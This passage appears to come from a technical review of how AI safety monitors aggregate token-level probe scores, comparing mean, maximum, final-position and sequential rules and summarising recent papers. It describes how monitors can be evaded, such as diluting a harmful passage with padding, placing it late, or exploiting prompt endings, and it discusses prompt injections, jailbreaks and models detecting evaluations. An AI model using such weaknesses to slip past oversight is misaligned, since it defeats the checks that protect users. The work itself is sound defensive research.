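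*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which combines repeated forecasts of one event, gives an example of the first situation. If the forecasts are near 0.95 and one run in five fails, the mean probability drops by about 9 percentage points, but the mean logit, converted back to a probability, drops by only about 4. These figures are consistent with counting a failed run as 0.5, or a logit of 0. Logit averaging still did not consistently do better in that work.

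*Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) combines classifiers that each read one type of input. On one dataset, averaging logits gave the highest accuracy for every ensemble of two to eight classifiers, and averaging uncalibrated probabilities gave the lowest. Accuracy fell in between when the probabilities were first calibrated to better match how often each classifier was right.

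Averaging probabilities can also work well. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, asked models whether an input was unsafe, using 15 wordings of the question. On log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, the average of the 15 probabilities beat the best single wording in 13 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark.

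All three works average over runs, classifiers or wordings rather than over neighbouring tokens in one text, so an operator would have to test both averages on its own probe.

### When length reverses a correlation

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the log-probability of a string is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. These are never above zero, so longer strings tend to have lower sums. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens is meant to correct for length, but it can itself introduce a pattern into the scores.

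Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, found that this division reversed the sign of a correlation. Telling a model that it loves owls changes how likely it is to name particular numbers, and telling it that it loves a particular number changes how likely it is to name an owl. To test whether the two effects go together, Velmurugan took each of 18 animals and correlated two scores across 1,110 strings of one to three digits: the number's score when the prompt praised the animal, and the animal's score when the prompt praised the number. He then averaged the correlations over the animals.

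In two Llama models, which store each of these numbers as a single token, the result was weakly positive, at about 0.11 and 0.08. Two small Qwen models split numbers into separate digits, so the digit scores had to be combined somehow, and the answer depended on how:

| Number score | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over digits, all lengths | -0.098 | -0.162 |
| Average per digit, all lengths | +0.097 | +0.233 |
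| Average per digit, length controlled | -0.049 | -0.032 |
| Sum over digits, three-digit strings only | -0.050 | -0.048 |

Velmurugan controlled for length by standardising both scores within each group of strings of the same length, which removes any difference between the groups. The positive correlation disappeared.

Among strings of equal length, the sum and the average give the same correlation, because each average is the sum divided by the same number. The reversal can therefore only come from differences between one-, two- and three-digit strings. Suppose the first digit has a log-probability of -4 and each later digit -2. The sums for the three lengths are -4, -6 and -8, but the averages are -4, -3 and about -2.7, so the longest strings have the lowest sum and the highest average. If animal scores are also higher for longer strings, they will correlate negatively with the sums and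 positively with the averages. Velmurugan explains the result using the law of total covariance, with strings grouped by length. The sign changed even though only 110 of the 1,110 strings, about a tenth, have fewer than three digits.

The three-digit strings give the cleanest comparison, and they show little association. The 95% interval is -0.124 to +0.027 in the smaller model and -0.088 to -0.008 in the larger one. Someone who saw only the per-digit averages would have concluded that the positive association in Llama also holds in Qwen.

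This study measures how prompts change what a model is likely to write. It does not test a monitor, and none of its scores represent danger. It covers only two small Qwen models, and all the correlations are weak. The same arithmetic applies to monitoring, though. If the average token score and the amount of harm both vary with text length, they can correlate because of length alone. An operator can check for this by comparing texts of similar length.

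Averaging over tokens can also distort grammar tests. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) compares how strongly models prefer singular or plural verbs, some of which take two tokens. After the early stages of training, the average log-probability of a two-token singular verb was always higher than that of its one-token plural. Dividing by the number of tokens had overcorrected for length, probably because the second token of a word is easy to predict after the first.

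Length can also enter through the activations. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained probes to judge whether a claim is true. They followed each claim with the question "Is this claim true?", answered once with Yes and once with No, and had the probe read the difference between the two versions' activations. The versions are identical up to the last token, and later tokens cannot affect earlier ones. So if each version is averaged over its L tokens before subtracting, everything except the last token cancels:

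difference of averages = last-token difference / L

The measured ratio matched the token count almost exactly. The typical prompt had 17 to 20 tokens in a collection of short factual statements and 194 to 196 in a collection of film reviews, so averaging shrinks the signal about ten times more for the reviews. For example, after averaging, a last-token difference of 2 in a 20-token prompt becomes 0.10 and a difference of 10 in a 200-token prompt becomes 0.05, so the weaker signal ranks higher.

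When Gorbett and colleagues read the last token instead of averaging, the probes of two models both accepted the same false claim less often. The rate fell from 11.0% to 9.1% with one kind of probe and from 12.2% to 8.8% with another. With the first kind, it fell by nine percentage points on a dataset of longer claims and by less than one on the short statements, as the formula would predict. Averaging distorted these rates but did not change any of the paper's conclusions. The exact cancellation depends on the paired design, so it does not affect a monitor that averages the scores of a single text.

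### Where the mean works well

Despite these faults, the mean is useful because a single stray token hardly changes it. The stray token in the harmless text B scored 4 points more than its neighbours but raised B's mean by only 0.04. The mean also suits cases where the evidence is spread over a whole text, because many weak signals can add up.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compares probes that average over tokens with probes that read only the last token, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on everything in it, and averaging detected this better, with an AUROC of 0.774 against 0.686. The last-token probe did better on sycophancy, where an assistant agrees with a user's false claim, with 0.847 against 0.825. The replies in that test followed a template, such as "I think 18 - 12 = 5",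 and only the answer at the end showed whether the assistant was being sycophantic. Averaging diluted that answer with words that every reply shared.

The mean no longer leads on high-stakes conversations when false alarms are strictly limited. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 5.1% of these conversations and the last-token probe caught 5.5%. That difference is too small to matter, and neither probe would be much use on its own.

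Averaging has a clearer advantage when a model reasons at length before it answers. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) uses probes on the reasoning to predict whether the response will be harmful. Average pooling reached an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.720 for the last token, though max pooling did slightly better than averaging.

Averaging over a prompt's tokens sometimes works about as well as reading only the last one. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted errors in the earlier steps of arithmetic problems and trained probes to detect them. In all five model setups, the two methods gave AUROCs within 0.005 of each other, and all were at least 0.98. But when they used the probes to predict whether the planted error would lead to a wrong final answer, the AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.53, close to chance.

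The best argument for the mean is how it behaves on unfamiliar data. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained probes to predict which of a model's answers were unreliable, then tested them on datasets and tasks absent from the training data. Their measure is 1 for a perfect ranking of the answers and 0 for guessing:

| Tokens the probe reads | Familiar data | Changed data |
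|---|---|---|
| Average of response tokens | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Last response token | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| One random response token | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Average of all tokens, context included | 0.33 | 0.07 |

On familiar data, the average and the last response token score almost the same, so an ordinary test would give no reason to prefer either. On a new kind of task, however, the average scored 0.25 and the last token 0.09. Even the best rule lost more than half its score on changed data. These probes are meant to detect unreliable answers, and nobody has shown that monitors for harm would behave the same way.

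The last row of the table shows that including the context in the average removed most of its advantage. The context, which includes the question, adds many tokens that reveal little about whether the answer is right. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* deals with a similar problem by leaving out the formatting tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends. These tokens made up 53% of the tokens in its high-stakes training examples and were the same in every one.

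## Taking the highest token score

Harmless padding lowers a text's mean token score, but it cannot lower the highest score if the harmful tokens' scores stay the same. It can raise the highest score, because each added token might receive a mistakenly high score.

### How false alarms grow with length

Suppose each harmless token scores above the threshold with probability p, independently of the others. It stays below with probability 1 - p, so all n tokens of a harmless text stay below with probability (1 - p)ⁿ. Under the maximum rule a single high token flags the whole text, and the false-alarm rate is therefore

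1 - (1 - p)ⁿ

If a probe's false-alarm rate per token, p, is one in 100,000, it wrongly flags about 1% of texts with 1,000 tokens, 63% of those with 100,000 and over 99.9% of those with 900,000. Keeping the rate for 900,000-token texts at 1% would require a p of about one in 90 million.

The same arithmetic applies when one task gives a monitor several chances to raise an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) studies monitors for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools. A 5% false-alarm rate per chance becomes an overall rate of 40.1% over ten independent chances and 64.2% over twenty. Gao also shows that, even without independence, n chances with a false-alarm rate of p each give an overall rate between p, if the false alarms all occur together, and n × p, if no two ever do.

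Token scores fall in between, because neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores. Itkin (2026) measured this in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* for a neural network that scores tokens for hallucination, meaning claims with no basis in the source material. Consecutive scores had a correlation of 0.94, and the correlation lasted for roughly 22 tokens, so high scores come in runs. If a run above the threshold lasts c tokens on average, the text behaves roughly like one with n / c independent tokens. With c at 22 and p still at one in 100,000, the false-alarm rate drops from 63% to about 4% at 100,000 tokens, and from over 99.9% to about 34% at 900,000.

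These figures are rough, since runs above a high threshold may be shorter than the correlation time suggests. Correlation delays the growth in false alarms but does not stop it. It also casts doubt on Itkin's remark that a 120-token text offers about 120 independent chances to misfire, since dividing 120 by 22 gives five or six.

### A long harmless text against a short harmful one

Longer texts tend to have higher maximum token scores, regardless of the threshold. If two harmless texts have n and m tokens, and all scores are drawn independently from the same distribution, the highest score is equally likely to fall on any token. It therefore falls in the first text with probability n / (n + m). A harmless text of 900,000 tokens would outscore one of 1,000 tokens 99.9% of the time.

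Taking the highest token score can make a useless monitor look good. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors for repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its token limit. Its baselines included random alarms, which flag each token with a fixed probability and use no information about the response. When each response was scored by its highest token score, the random alarms reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90 on three models. The looping responses all ran to the limit of 4,096 tokens, while most healthy ones ended sooner. By the formula above, a 4,096-token response outscores a 500-token one 89% of the time. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the random alarms caught only about a third of the loops.

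If the harmful texts in a test set are the short ones, length has the opposite effect. A monitor with no information would then score well below 0.5, and one with some information could still rank most pairs in the wrong order.

To see how high the maximum climbs, suppose that harmless token scores are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

| Tokens in the text | Average highest score | False-alarm rate with a threshold of 4.26 | Threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate |
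|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.1% | 3.72 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1% | 4.26 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 63% | 5.20 |
| 900,000 | 4.8 | over 99.9% | 5.59 |

If a short harmful text has a highest score of 4, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens has a 3% chance of outscoring it, and one of 100,000 tokens has a 96% chance. The highest score rises by only 2.3 points as the text gets 9,000 times longer, but that is enough to reverse the verdict. Real scores may have more extreme outliers than a normal distribution, which would make the highest score rise faster.

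### Why live monitors take a maximum

A live monitor that stops a response at the first score above the threshold applies the maximum rule, however it computes the running score after each token. The running score could be a single token score, a moving average or a cumulative sum. If the monitor waits for several high tokens in a row, the running score is the lowest of the last few token scores. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses the equivalence between stopping at the first high score and thresholding the maximum to monitor agents step by step. Smoothing can make false alarms much rarer, but a longer text still has more chances to trigger one. This may partly explain why the moving-average probe that Kramár and colleagues tested flagged so many long harmless prompts.

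A monitor that averages all tokens so far still takes a maximum if it can stop early, because it stops the text if the highest running mean crosses the threshold. B, the harmless text, has one stray token at 4.5 and 99 others at 0.5. If the stray token comes first, the running mean starts at 4.5 and falls to 0.54 by the end. With a threshold of 1, a review of the finished text passes B, but a live monitor stops it at the first token. An operator who chooses a threshold using finished texts and then applies it live will get more false alarms than expected.

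Benchmarks for live monitors often use the maximum rule too. *NExT-Guard* (2026), for instance, counts a response as unsafe if the monitor triggers at any time. Results under this rule do not show when the alarm came. De Negri and colleagues demonstrated this by shuffling the token scores within each response, which leaves the highest score and the AUROC unchanged. Before the shuffle, 24% to 43% of the alarms on looping responses came before the loop began, depending on the probe. Shuffling raised that share to 95% or 96%. Keeping only each response's highest score instead lowered it to 1% or 2%, again with the same AUROC. An operator who wants to stop harmful text before a user reads it has to measure timing separately.

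### Setting the threshold by length

When a monitor scores a finished prompt, it knows the length and can use a higher threshold for longer texts. The operator first chooses a false-alarm rate α for the whole text, then solves the formula for the rate per token:

p = 1 - (1 - α)^(1/n), or roughly α / n

For α = 1% and n = 100,000, p is about one in 10 million. Under the normal distribution above, a token score exceeds 5.20 with that probability, so 5.20 is the threshold.

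When most texts are short, a single threshold for all lengths can have a low overall false-alarm rate and still flag many harmless long texts. Suppose 99% of harmless texts have 1,000 tokens and 1% have 100,000. A threshold with an overall false-alarm rate of 1% would flag about 0.6% of the short texts and 44% of the long ones.

Nobody should trust a normal curve to predict events that happen once in 10 million tokens. The method of Sadhuka and colleagues avoids the problem by working with whole texts. Adapted to thresholds by length, it has three steps:

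1. Collect harmless texts of similar length that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Record the highest running score in each.
3. Sort these maxima and use one near the top as the threshold.

Correlation between tokens doesn't matter here, because only the texts need to be independent. The number of texts limits how low a false-alarm rate the operator can guarantee. Suppose the operator collects N harmless texts and sets the threshold at the highest token score found in any of them. The true false-alarm rate can exceed α only if all N maximum scores fall below the level that a share α of harmless texts exceed, which has probability (1 - α)^N. To be 95% sure that the rate is at most 5%, the operator needs 59 texts. For a rate of at most 1%, it needs 299. Each range of text lengths needs its own set of texts.

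Very long harmless texts may be hard to collect in such numbers. One of Gao's tests, on agents that use a web browser, had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold. Even a 10% false-alarm rate would have required 29, so Gao's procedure set no threshold.

The guarantee also assumes that future traffic resembles the calibration texts. De Negri and colleagues aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5% and got 4.5% to 5.6% on new responses from the same sources, but less than 1% on two unfamiliar sources. In Gao's test of agents exposed to malicious instructions, thresholds meant to keep the rate at or below 10% instead gave 18.7% to 20%.

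### What the maximum keeps visible

Raising the threshold with length means missing some harmful passages, but far fewer than the mean misses. Suppose a text contains a five-token passage scoring 5 per token, and its other tokens follow the same normal distribution. The threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate stays below 5 until the text reaches about 35,000 tokens, so the maximum detects the passage in any shorter text. The passage adds 25 / n to the mean score of an n-token text, and the threshold for the mean at the same false-alarm rate is 2.33 / √n. The passage alone lifts the mean above that threshold only in texts of up to about 115 tokens, roughly 1/300 of the limit for the maximum.

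The mean does better than the maximum, however, when the evidence is weak but spread throughout the text. If every token in a 100-token text scores half a point higher than usual, then at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the mean catches the text 99.6% of the time and the maximum only about 6% of the time.

Some of the best evidence for taking the maximum comes from an experiment that changed only the aggregation rule. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers*, Cunningham and colleagues trained probes on average activations to recognise requests for help with biological weapons, then scored test prompts by either the mean or the highest value of a short moving average. With the mean, the probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested, which needs about 0.6% of the main model's compute. With the highest moving average, it performed between classifiers that need about 2% and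 9%. This supports taking a maximum after light smoothing, but does not show how well the single highest token score would have done.

The same reasoning appears outside monitoring. *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the neurons in a model that respond to harmful prompts. It records each neuron's strongest response anywhere in the prompt, because an average could dilute a signal confined to a few tokens.

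### When the length is unknown

A live monitor can't set its threshold by length, because it doesn't know how long the response will be. One solution is to divide the allowed false-alarm rate among successive segments so that the shares never add up to more than the total. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025), which concerns when an answer is sufficient rather than when it is safe, gives segment number j a share of

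6δ / (π²j²)

where δ is the total. The sum of 1/j² over all segments is π²/6, so the shares add up to exactly δ. With δ at 1%, the first segment gets 0.61%, the second 0.15% and the tenth 0.006%.

The total holds for a response of any length and with any correlation between segments, but each later segment needs a higher threshold. If each segment has 1,000 tokens and scores follow the normal distribution above, the threshold rises from about 4.4 in the first segment to 6.7 in the 900th. If the operator had known the length in advance, a threshold of 5.59 would have been enough for every segment. The higher thresholds in later segments would help an attacker who can place a harmful passage late in the response.

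**Cumulative sums.** The statistician E. S. Page proposed another approach in 1954, the cumulative-sum test or CUSUM. It adds up evidence over neighbouring tokens and starts again from zero whenever the total would go negative:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + sₜ - k)

Here k is a reference value between typical harmless and harmful scores, and the monitor raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold. In H, the harmful text from the opening example, dangerous tokens score 4 and the rest score -1, so k could be 1.5. Each dangerous token then adds 2.5, and the sum reaches 12.5 after the five-token passage. In B, the stray token adds 3 and the ordinary tokens bring the sum back down. With a threshold of 8, the monitor flags H at the fourth dangerous token and does not flag B. The operator doesn't need to know the passage's length in advance.

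CUSUM works poorly when texts have different baselines. In P, the text whose harmless tokens score 2, each harmless token would add 0.5 to the sum, and 17 in a row would raise an alarm. Even with a suitable k, the alarm depends on the highest value of the sum, so longer texts are more likely to raise false alarms.

Itkin tested CUSUM at an average of one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens, which is far too many for most services. With scores from a neural network, CUSUM caught 24% of hallucinations, on average 11.5 tokens after they began. A simple threshold on a linear model's scores caught 31% but took 30.8 tokens. Most of the speed gain came from better token scores. Replacing the linear model with a nonlinear one saved 12.9 tokens, and adding up the evidence saved another 4.5.

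An e-process limits the chance of a false alarm, however long the text is. It works like a gambler's fortune that starts at 1. At each token, the monitor multiplies the fortune by a factor that must average at most 1 if the text is harmless, whatever tokens came before. The chance that the fortune ever reaches 1/α on harmless text is then at most α, so a threshold of 100 keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 1%. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) explains that the test can stop at any point without losing this guarantee.

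The method works well for watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a developer hides in a model's output. *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (2026) describes a detector that raises an alarm if the evidence reaches 20 at any of 700 tokens, which in theory keeps false alarms at or below 5%. One version had a measured false-alarm rate of 0.74% and a miss rate of 5.22%. The mathematics of the watermark determines how unmarked text should score, but no such theory exists for harmless text. A safety monitor therefore has to estimate the factors from data, and the exact guarantee no longer applies. For this reason, Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the evidence with classifiers and then set the threshold using the maxima of successful runs.

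Dilution can also affect an e-process. Suppose each ordinary token multiplies the fortune by 0.9 and each suspicious one doubles it, which is a fair bet if one harmless token in 11 looks suspicious. At the start of a text, five suspicious tokens in a row take the fortune past 20. After 100 ordinary tokens, the fortune is about 0.00003, and it takes 20 suspicious tokens in a row to pass 20. Resetting the fortune, as CUSUM does, would fix this but break the guarantee. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) uses such a reset to detect degenerating text, and notes that its false-alarm rate must be measured.

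It is not clear that these tests beat a well-chosen fixed threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared the method of Sadhuka and colleagues with a single threshold calibrated on whole sequences. On FineHarm, a dataset with token-level scores for harmful responses, the single threshold caught nearly all the harmful responses, more than the sequential test did. On conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, scored turn by turn, one version of the sequential test caught more. The single threshold raised its alarms earlier on both. It is the same at every position, and Schirmer and colleagues leave thresholds that vary by step to future work.

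### Streaming monitors trained on token labels

A better token score helps under any of these rules, and labelling individual tokens for training is one way to get it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a streaming monitor that rates each token of a response as safe, controversial or unsafe. Labelling tokens by hand would be slow, so the team derived the labels from responses already labelled as a whole. For each token in a harmful response, several language models continued the text from that point. The token became a candidate if a safety classifier judged at least 85% of the continuations unsafe or controversial.

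That alone would mark some tokens too early, since a response can start harmless and become harmful later. A second language model therefore classified whether the text up to that token was already unsafe, without predicting what came next. The first token to meet both conditions marked the start of the harm, and every later token got the same label as the response. Each label shows whether the response has become harmful by that point, so a good token score should rise when the harm starts and stay high.

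In use, the monitor flags a response only after two consecutive tokens look unsafe or controversial. If false flags were independent and occurred on one token in 1,000, the chance of two in a row at a given position would be one in a million. With scores as strongly correlated as Itkin's, requiring a second token would protect much less against false flags.

The team compared the streaming monitor with a version that reads the whole response before judging it. Their measure was F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts flagged, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Averaged over English response benchmarks, the results were:

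| Model size (parameters) | Reads the full response | Streaming |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| 4 billion | 83.7 | 81.8 |
| 8 billion | 83.9 | 81.1 |

The loss of two to three points is modest compared with the benefit of being able to stop a response midway. Human annotators marked the first harmful sentence in each of 813 responses, and the monitor's first flagged token fell within that sentence in about 86% of them. In 569 responses that included the model's reasoning, which is less structured, the monitor detected the harm within the first 128 tokens about 66.8% of the time.

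As De Negri and colleagues point out, the timing test contains only unsafe responses, so it cannot measure how often the monitor would interrupt a harmless one. The F1 averages include harmless texts but don't separate short texts from long ones. An operator needs that comparison most, because the maximum score grows with text length.

Token labels may not be necessary either. *Kelp* (2025) presents a streaming monitor trained only on labels for whole responses and reports a higher F1 than Qwen3Guard's streaming version in most of its comparisons on public datasets.

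## Reading the final position

The final-position rule uses only the score at the last token. H, the harmful text from the opening example, scores -1 under this rule because its dangerous passage ends before that token. In practice, however, a probe's score is computed from the activations at the last token, which can carry information from the whole text.

In most language models, a mechanism called attention updates the activations at each position, layer by layer, with a weighted mix of information from that position and the ones before it. Only the last position can therefore draw on the whole text. A monitor that reads only this position also avoids two problems of the earlier rules. It takes no average that padding could dilute, and it doesn't get more chances to raise a false alarm when the text is longer.

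But the final position doesn't necessarily use all the information available to it. Attention weights add up to one, so padding can dilute a short passage inside the model too, unless the model has learned to put most of the weight on that passage. Training also shapes activations to predict the next tokens rather than to summarise the text. At the end of a prompt, the next tokens are the start of the response, so the activations there may mostly reflect how the model is about to begin its response.

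Reading the final position is often enough to detect harm. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad scored the last token along a "harm direction", a set of weights like w in the linear probe. The score rose steadily from layer to layer for harmful prompts and stayed flat or fluctuated for harmless ones.

### Harm and the coming refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found a direction in the activations of chat models that controls whether they refuse. Removing it made the models refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Since models mostly refuse harmful requests, the same direction could plausibly be used to detect harm.

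Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, showed that a model's representation of harmfulness can differ from its representation of refusal. A chat template adds a few formatting tokens between the user's instruction and the response. The researchers read the activations at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the template. By either position, the model has processed the whole request.

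They then sorted requests by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. Refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones served as reference groups. The test was which group the model's mistakes resembled:

| Request | At the last instruction token | At the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
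| Harmless, but refused | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

The first position tends to sort requests by harm, and the second by whether the model is about to refuse or answer. The two readings disagree only when the model makes a mistake. A monitor that reads the last template token would therefore tend to rate a harmless request that the model refuses as more harmful than a harmful one that it answers, which is a verdict reversal.

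An ordinary test could easily miss this. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones, and a monitor scores a prompt 1 if the model will refuse it and 0 otherwise. Counting ties as half, the monitor's AUROC over all prompts is 0.925. Among the prompts the model answers, every score is 0, so the AUROC is 0.5. Among the model's mistakes, which are the harmful prompts it answers and the harmless ones it refuses, the AUROC is 0. The monitor looks accurate overall but misses every harmful prompt the model answers, and an operator most needs to catch those.

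*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* considers another explanation for the second column of the table. The activations at the end of the template might still represent harm, and the model might have misjudged these requests. To test this, the researchers added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" otherwise. They then steered the model by adding a direction to its activations as it ran.

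When the request was harmless, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Zhao and colleagues say that when the request is harmful, the refusal direction produces "No" where the model would otherwise answer "Certainly". If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely.

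A reader of the online post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as refusing. The researchers replied that the direction may work at a shallow level, by making the model produce words that often express refusal. The objection matters more for understanding refusal than for monitoring, because the score doesn't measure danger under either interpretation. *HARC* (2026) also finds that harmfulness and refusal are separable in both prompts and responses.

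If the last instruction token does represent harm, a monitor should do better by reading it. Zhao and colleagues built such a monitor, Latent Guard, and tested it on prompts that had got past the model's refusals. On prompts that used persuasion against Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. Training the model to accept harmful instructions left the harm signal largely unchanged. A monitor based on refusal could fail after such training, which aims to remove refusals.

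### The token that ends the text

The last token of an instruction differs from prompt to prompt, and its activations partly reflect which token it is. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, ran into this problem using the position that Zhao and colleagues recommended. For each of 75 separately pretrained billion-parameter models, they subtracted the average activations on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones to get a harm direction, then scored other prompts along it. In 71 of the models, the identity of the last token explained 97% to 99% of the variance in the scores.

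The likely cause is the choice of training examples. Among them, 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones, most of which presumably ended in punctuation. A direction fitted to these examples can separate them by whether they end in a full stop.

An invented example shows how this could reverse verdicts. Suppose harm adds 1 point to the final score and ending in a word adds 3. With the shares that Chang and colleagues report, the AUROC is 0.97, because the only pairs in the wrong order are a harmful text that ends in punctuation and a harmless text that ends in a word. Now suppose attackers end every prompt with a full stop, while 90% of ordinary users end theirs with a word. The AUROC falls to 0.10. Harm still adds a point among texts with the same ending, so this is also a case of Simpson's paradox.

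It is unclear how much this problem affects Zhao and colleagues' results. If their harmful and harmless requests also had different endings, answered harmful requests would resemble refused ones at the last instruction token even if the model had not detected the harm. The steering experiment is harder to explain this way, because a direction that represented only punctuation should not change the model's answer about harm. Chang and colleagues also found some signal shared across models that the endings do not explain. When they compared only prompts with the same last token, harm scores from different models correlated at 0.74 for most of the training datasets. They did not establish that this signal represents harm.

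Reading a template token helps because that token is the same in every prompt, but earlier tokens still influence its activations. In the models that Chang and colleagues examined, the last token of the instruction explained 19% to 57% of the variance in refusal scores at the last template token. Those scores still carried information about refusals. When two models trained on the same data differed on a prompt, the one with the higher refusal score tended to comply less often. The correlation was 0.575, and removing the effect of the last instruction token barely changed it (0.580).

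Evidence also suggests that template positions are good places to look for harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the assistant header, the formatting tokens that normally introduce a response, while the model is partway through a response. The activations at these inserted tokens separated harmful text from harmless text well, and the separation improved as the response grew longer. The safety signal was overwhelmingly concentrated in the header tokens rather than the response's own tokens. A monitor that checks responses may therefore work better if it adds a header and reads the activations there instead of at the last word the model wrote.

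This result may be consistent with the work of Zhao and colleagues. Because models usually refuse harmful requests, the signal at a template token can reflect harm in most texts and still be wrong when a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. To check for this, an operator would have to test the token separately on each of these two kinds of mistake.

### Where the evidence sits

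The final position is also a poor choice if the evidence appears early and later activations don't retain it. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied where signs of hallucination appear. They used responses in which annotators had marked the unsupported passages, and measured the model's uncertainty at each token in several ways, such as how widely it spread probability over possible next tokens. They then compared tokens at each position in the marked passages (first, second and so on) with tokens that were not hallucinated.

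The best measures detected the first hallucinated token with an AUROC close to 0.8 in all four models, but for later tokens in the same passage the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5. A plausible reason is that the model is uncertain when it starts to invent something, such as a name, but the rest of the name follows easily from its first part. By the end of the passage, the model may be as confident as it is when it writes something true.

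Pooling the tokens would hide most of this pattern. When each group of hallucinated tokens is compared with the same correct tokens, the pooled AUROC is the average of the groups' AUROCs, weighted by size. The typical passage had six to eight tokens. In a seven-token passage, one token at 0.80 and six at 0.52 would average

(0.80 + 6 × 0.52) / 7 = 0.56

Uncertainty detects hallucinations fairly well at the first token, but a researcher who saw only the 0.56 might conclude that it is nearly useless.

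Snel and Oh measured uncertainty about the next token and did not train probes on activations, so a probe might still find a trace of the invention at the end of the text. The first token was also much easier to detect in some responses than in others, so a monitor that relied on it would miss many cases. The result shows that a signal can be strong at one token and almost absent at the next, but not that this happens with every probe.

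Evidence about attacks is also concentrated at particular token positions. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models that translate activations into short written explanations. They generated one explanation for every position in their texts, 4.7 million in total, and had another model judge which ones described the threat. In three of their four datasets, only 1.3% to 30% of the explanations were relevant.

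One of these datasets contained prompt injections, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material the model is asked to process. Positions inside the hidden instruction gave relevant explanations 13 to 66 times as often as other positions, depending on the model. Torrielli and colleagues note that earlier work chose positions by convention, in one case reading only the final position before the answer. They trained a simple ranking method that used only the structure of the chat, such as who wrote each part and where the template tokens were. On three datasets, explaining only the top-ranked 5% of positions retained 95.8% of the success rate of explaining every position.

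These figures suggest that an operator should choose the position by testing several, since the informative positions differ between threats. The final position may still contain information about the attack, because an explanation can leave out information that a probe would find in the same activations.

The order of topics may matter for a similar reason. Suppose a user asks for help with a weapon and then for a cake recipe. The final activations may mostly reflect the recipe because it came last. An operator can check this by swapping the two requests. The content is the same in either order, so a large change in the final score would mean that the probe depends on the position of the harmful request.

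### Evaluation awareness

A score at the final position can separate two kinds of text without predicting much about how a model will respond to any one of them. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied whether models distinguish tests from real use. They built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts and read it at the last token of the prompt. In each pair, one prompt suggested a real user and the other an evaluator. In all six models, at least one layer separated benchmark prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7.

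They next checked whether the score predicted the models' responses. The models gave three responses to each of 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, and another language model rated from 0 to 3 how clearly each response showed awareness of being tested. The rank correlation between the score and this rating, which depends only on their order, stayed below 0.19 in absolute value in every layer of every model. In four of the six models, the score's highest correlation was lower than the highest for randomly chosen directions.

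The correlations are small partly because the models so rarely mentioned being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's responses got a rating of 0. If we ignore differences among the ratings above 0, and a share q of responses are above 0, the rank correlation is

√(12 × q × (1 - q)) × (AUROC - 0.5)

where the AUROC is for predicting which responses those are. In Qwen3-32B, q was 5.27%, so even a perfect prediction would give a correlation of only about 0.39. The highest correlation that Heidari and colleagues found for this model, 0.188, corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74 if the sign is right. But random directions reached 0.134, or an AUROC of about 0.67, so the probe's advantage is modest. For Nemotron3-49B, only 0.17% of responses were rated above 0, and the correlation could never exceed about 0.07.

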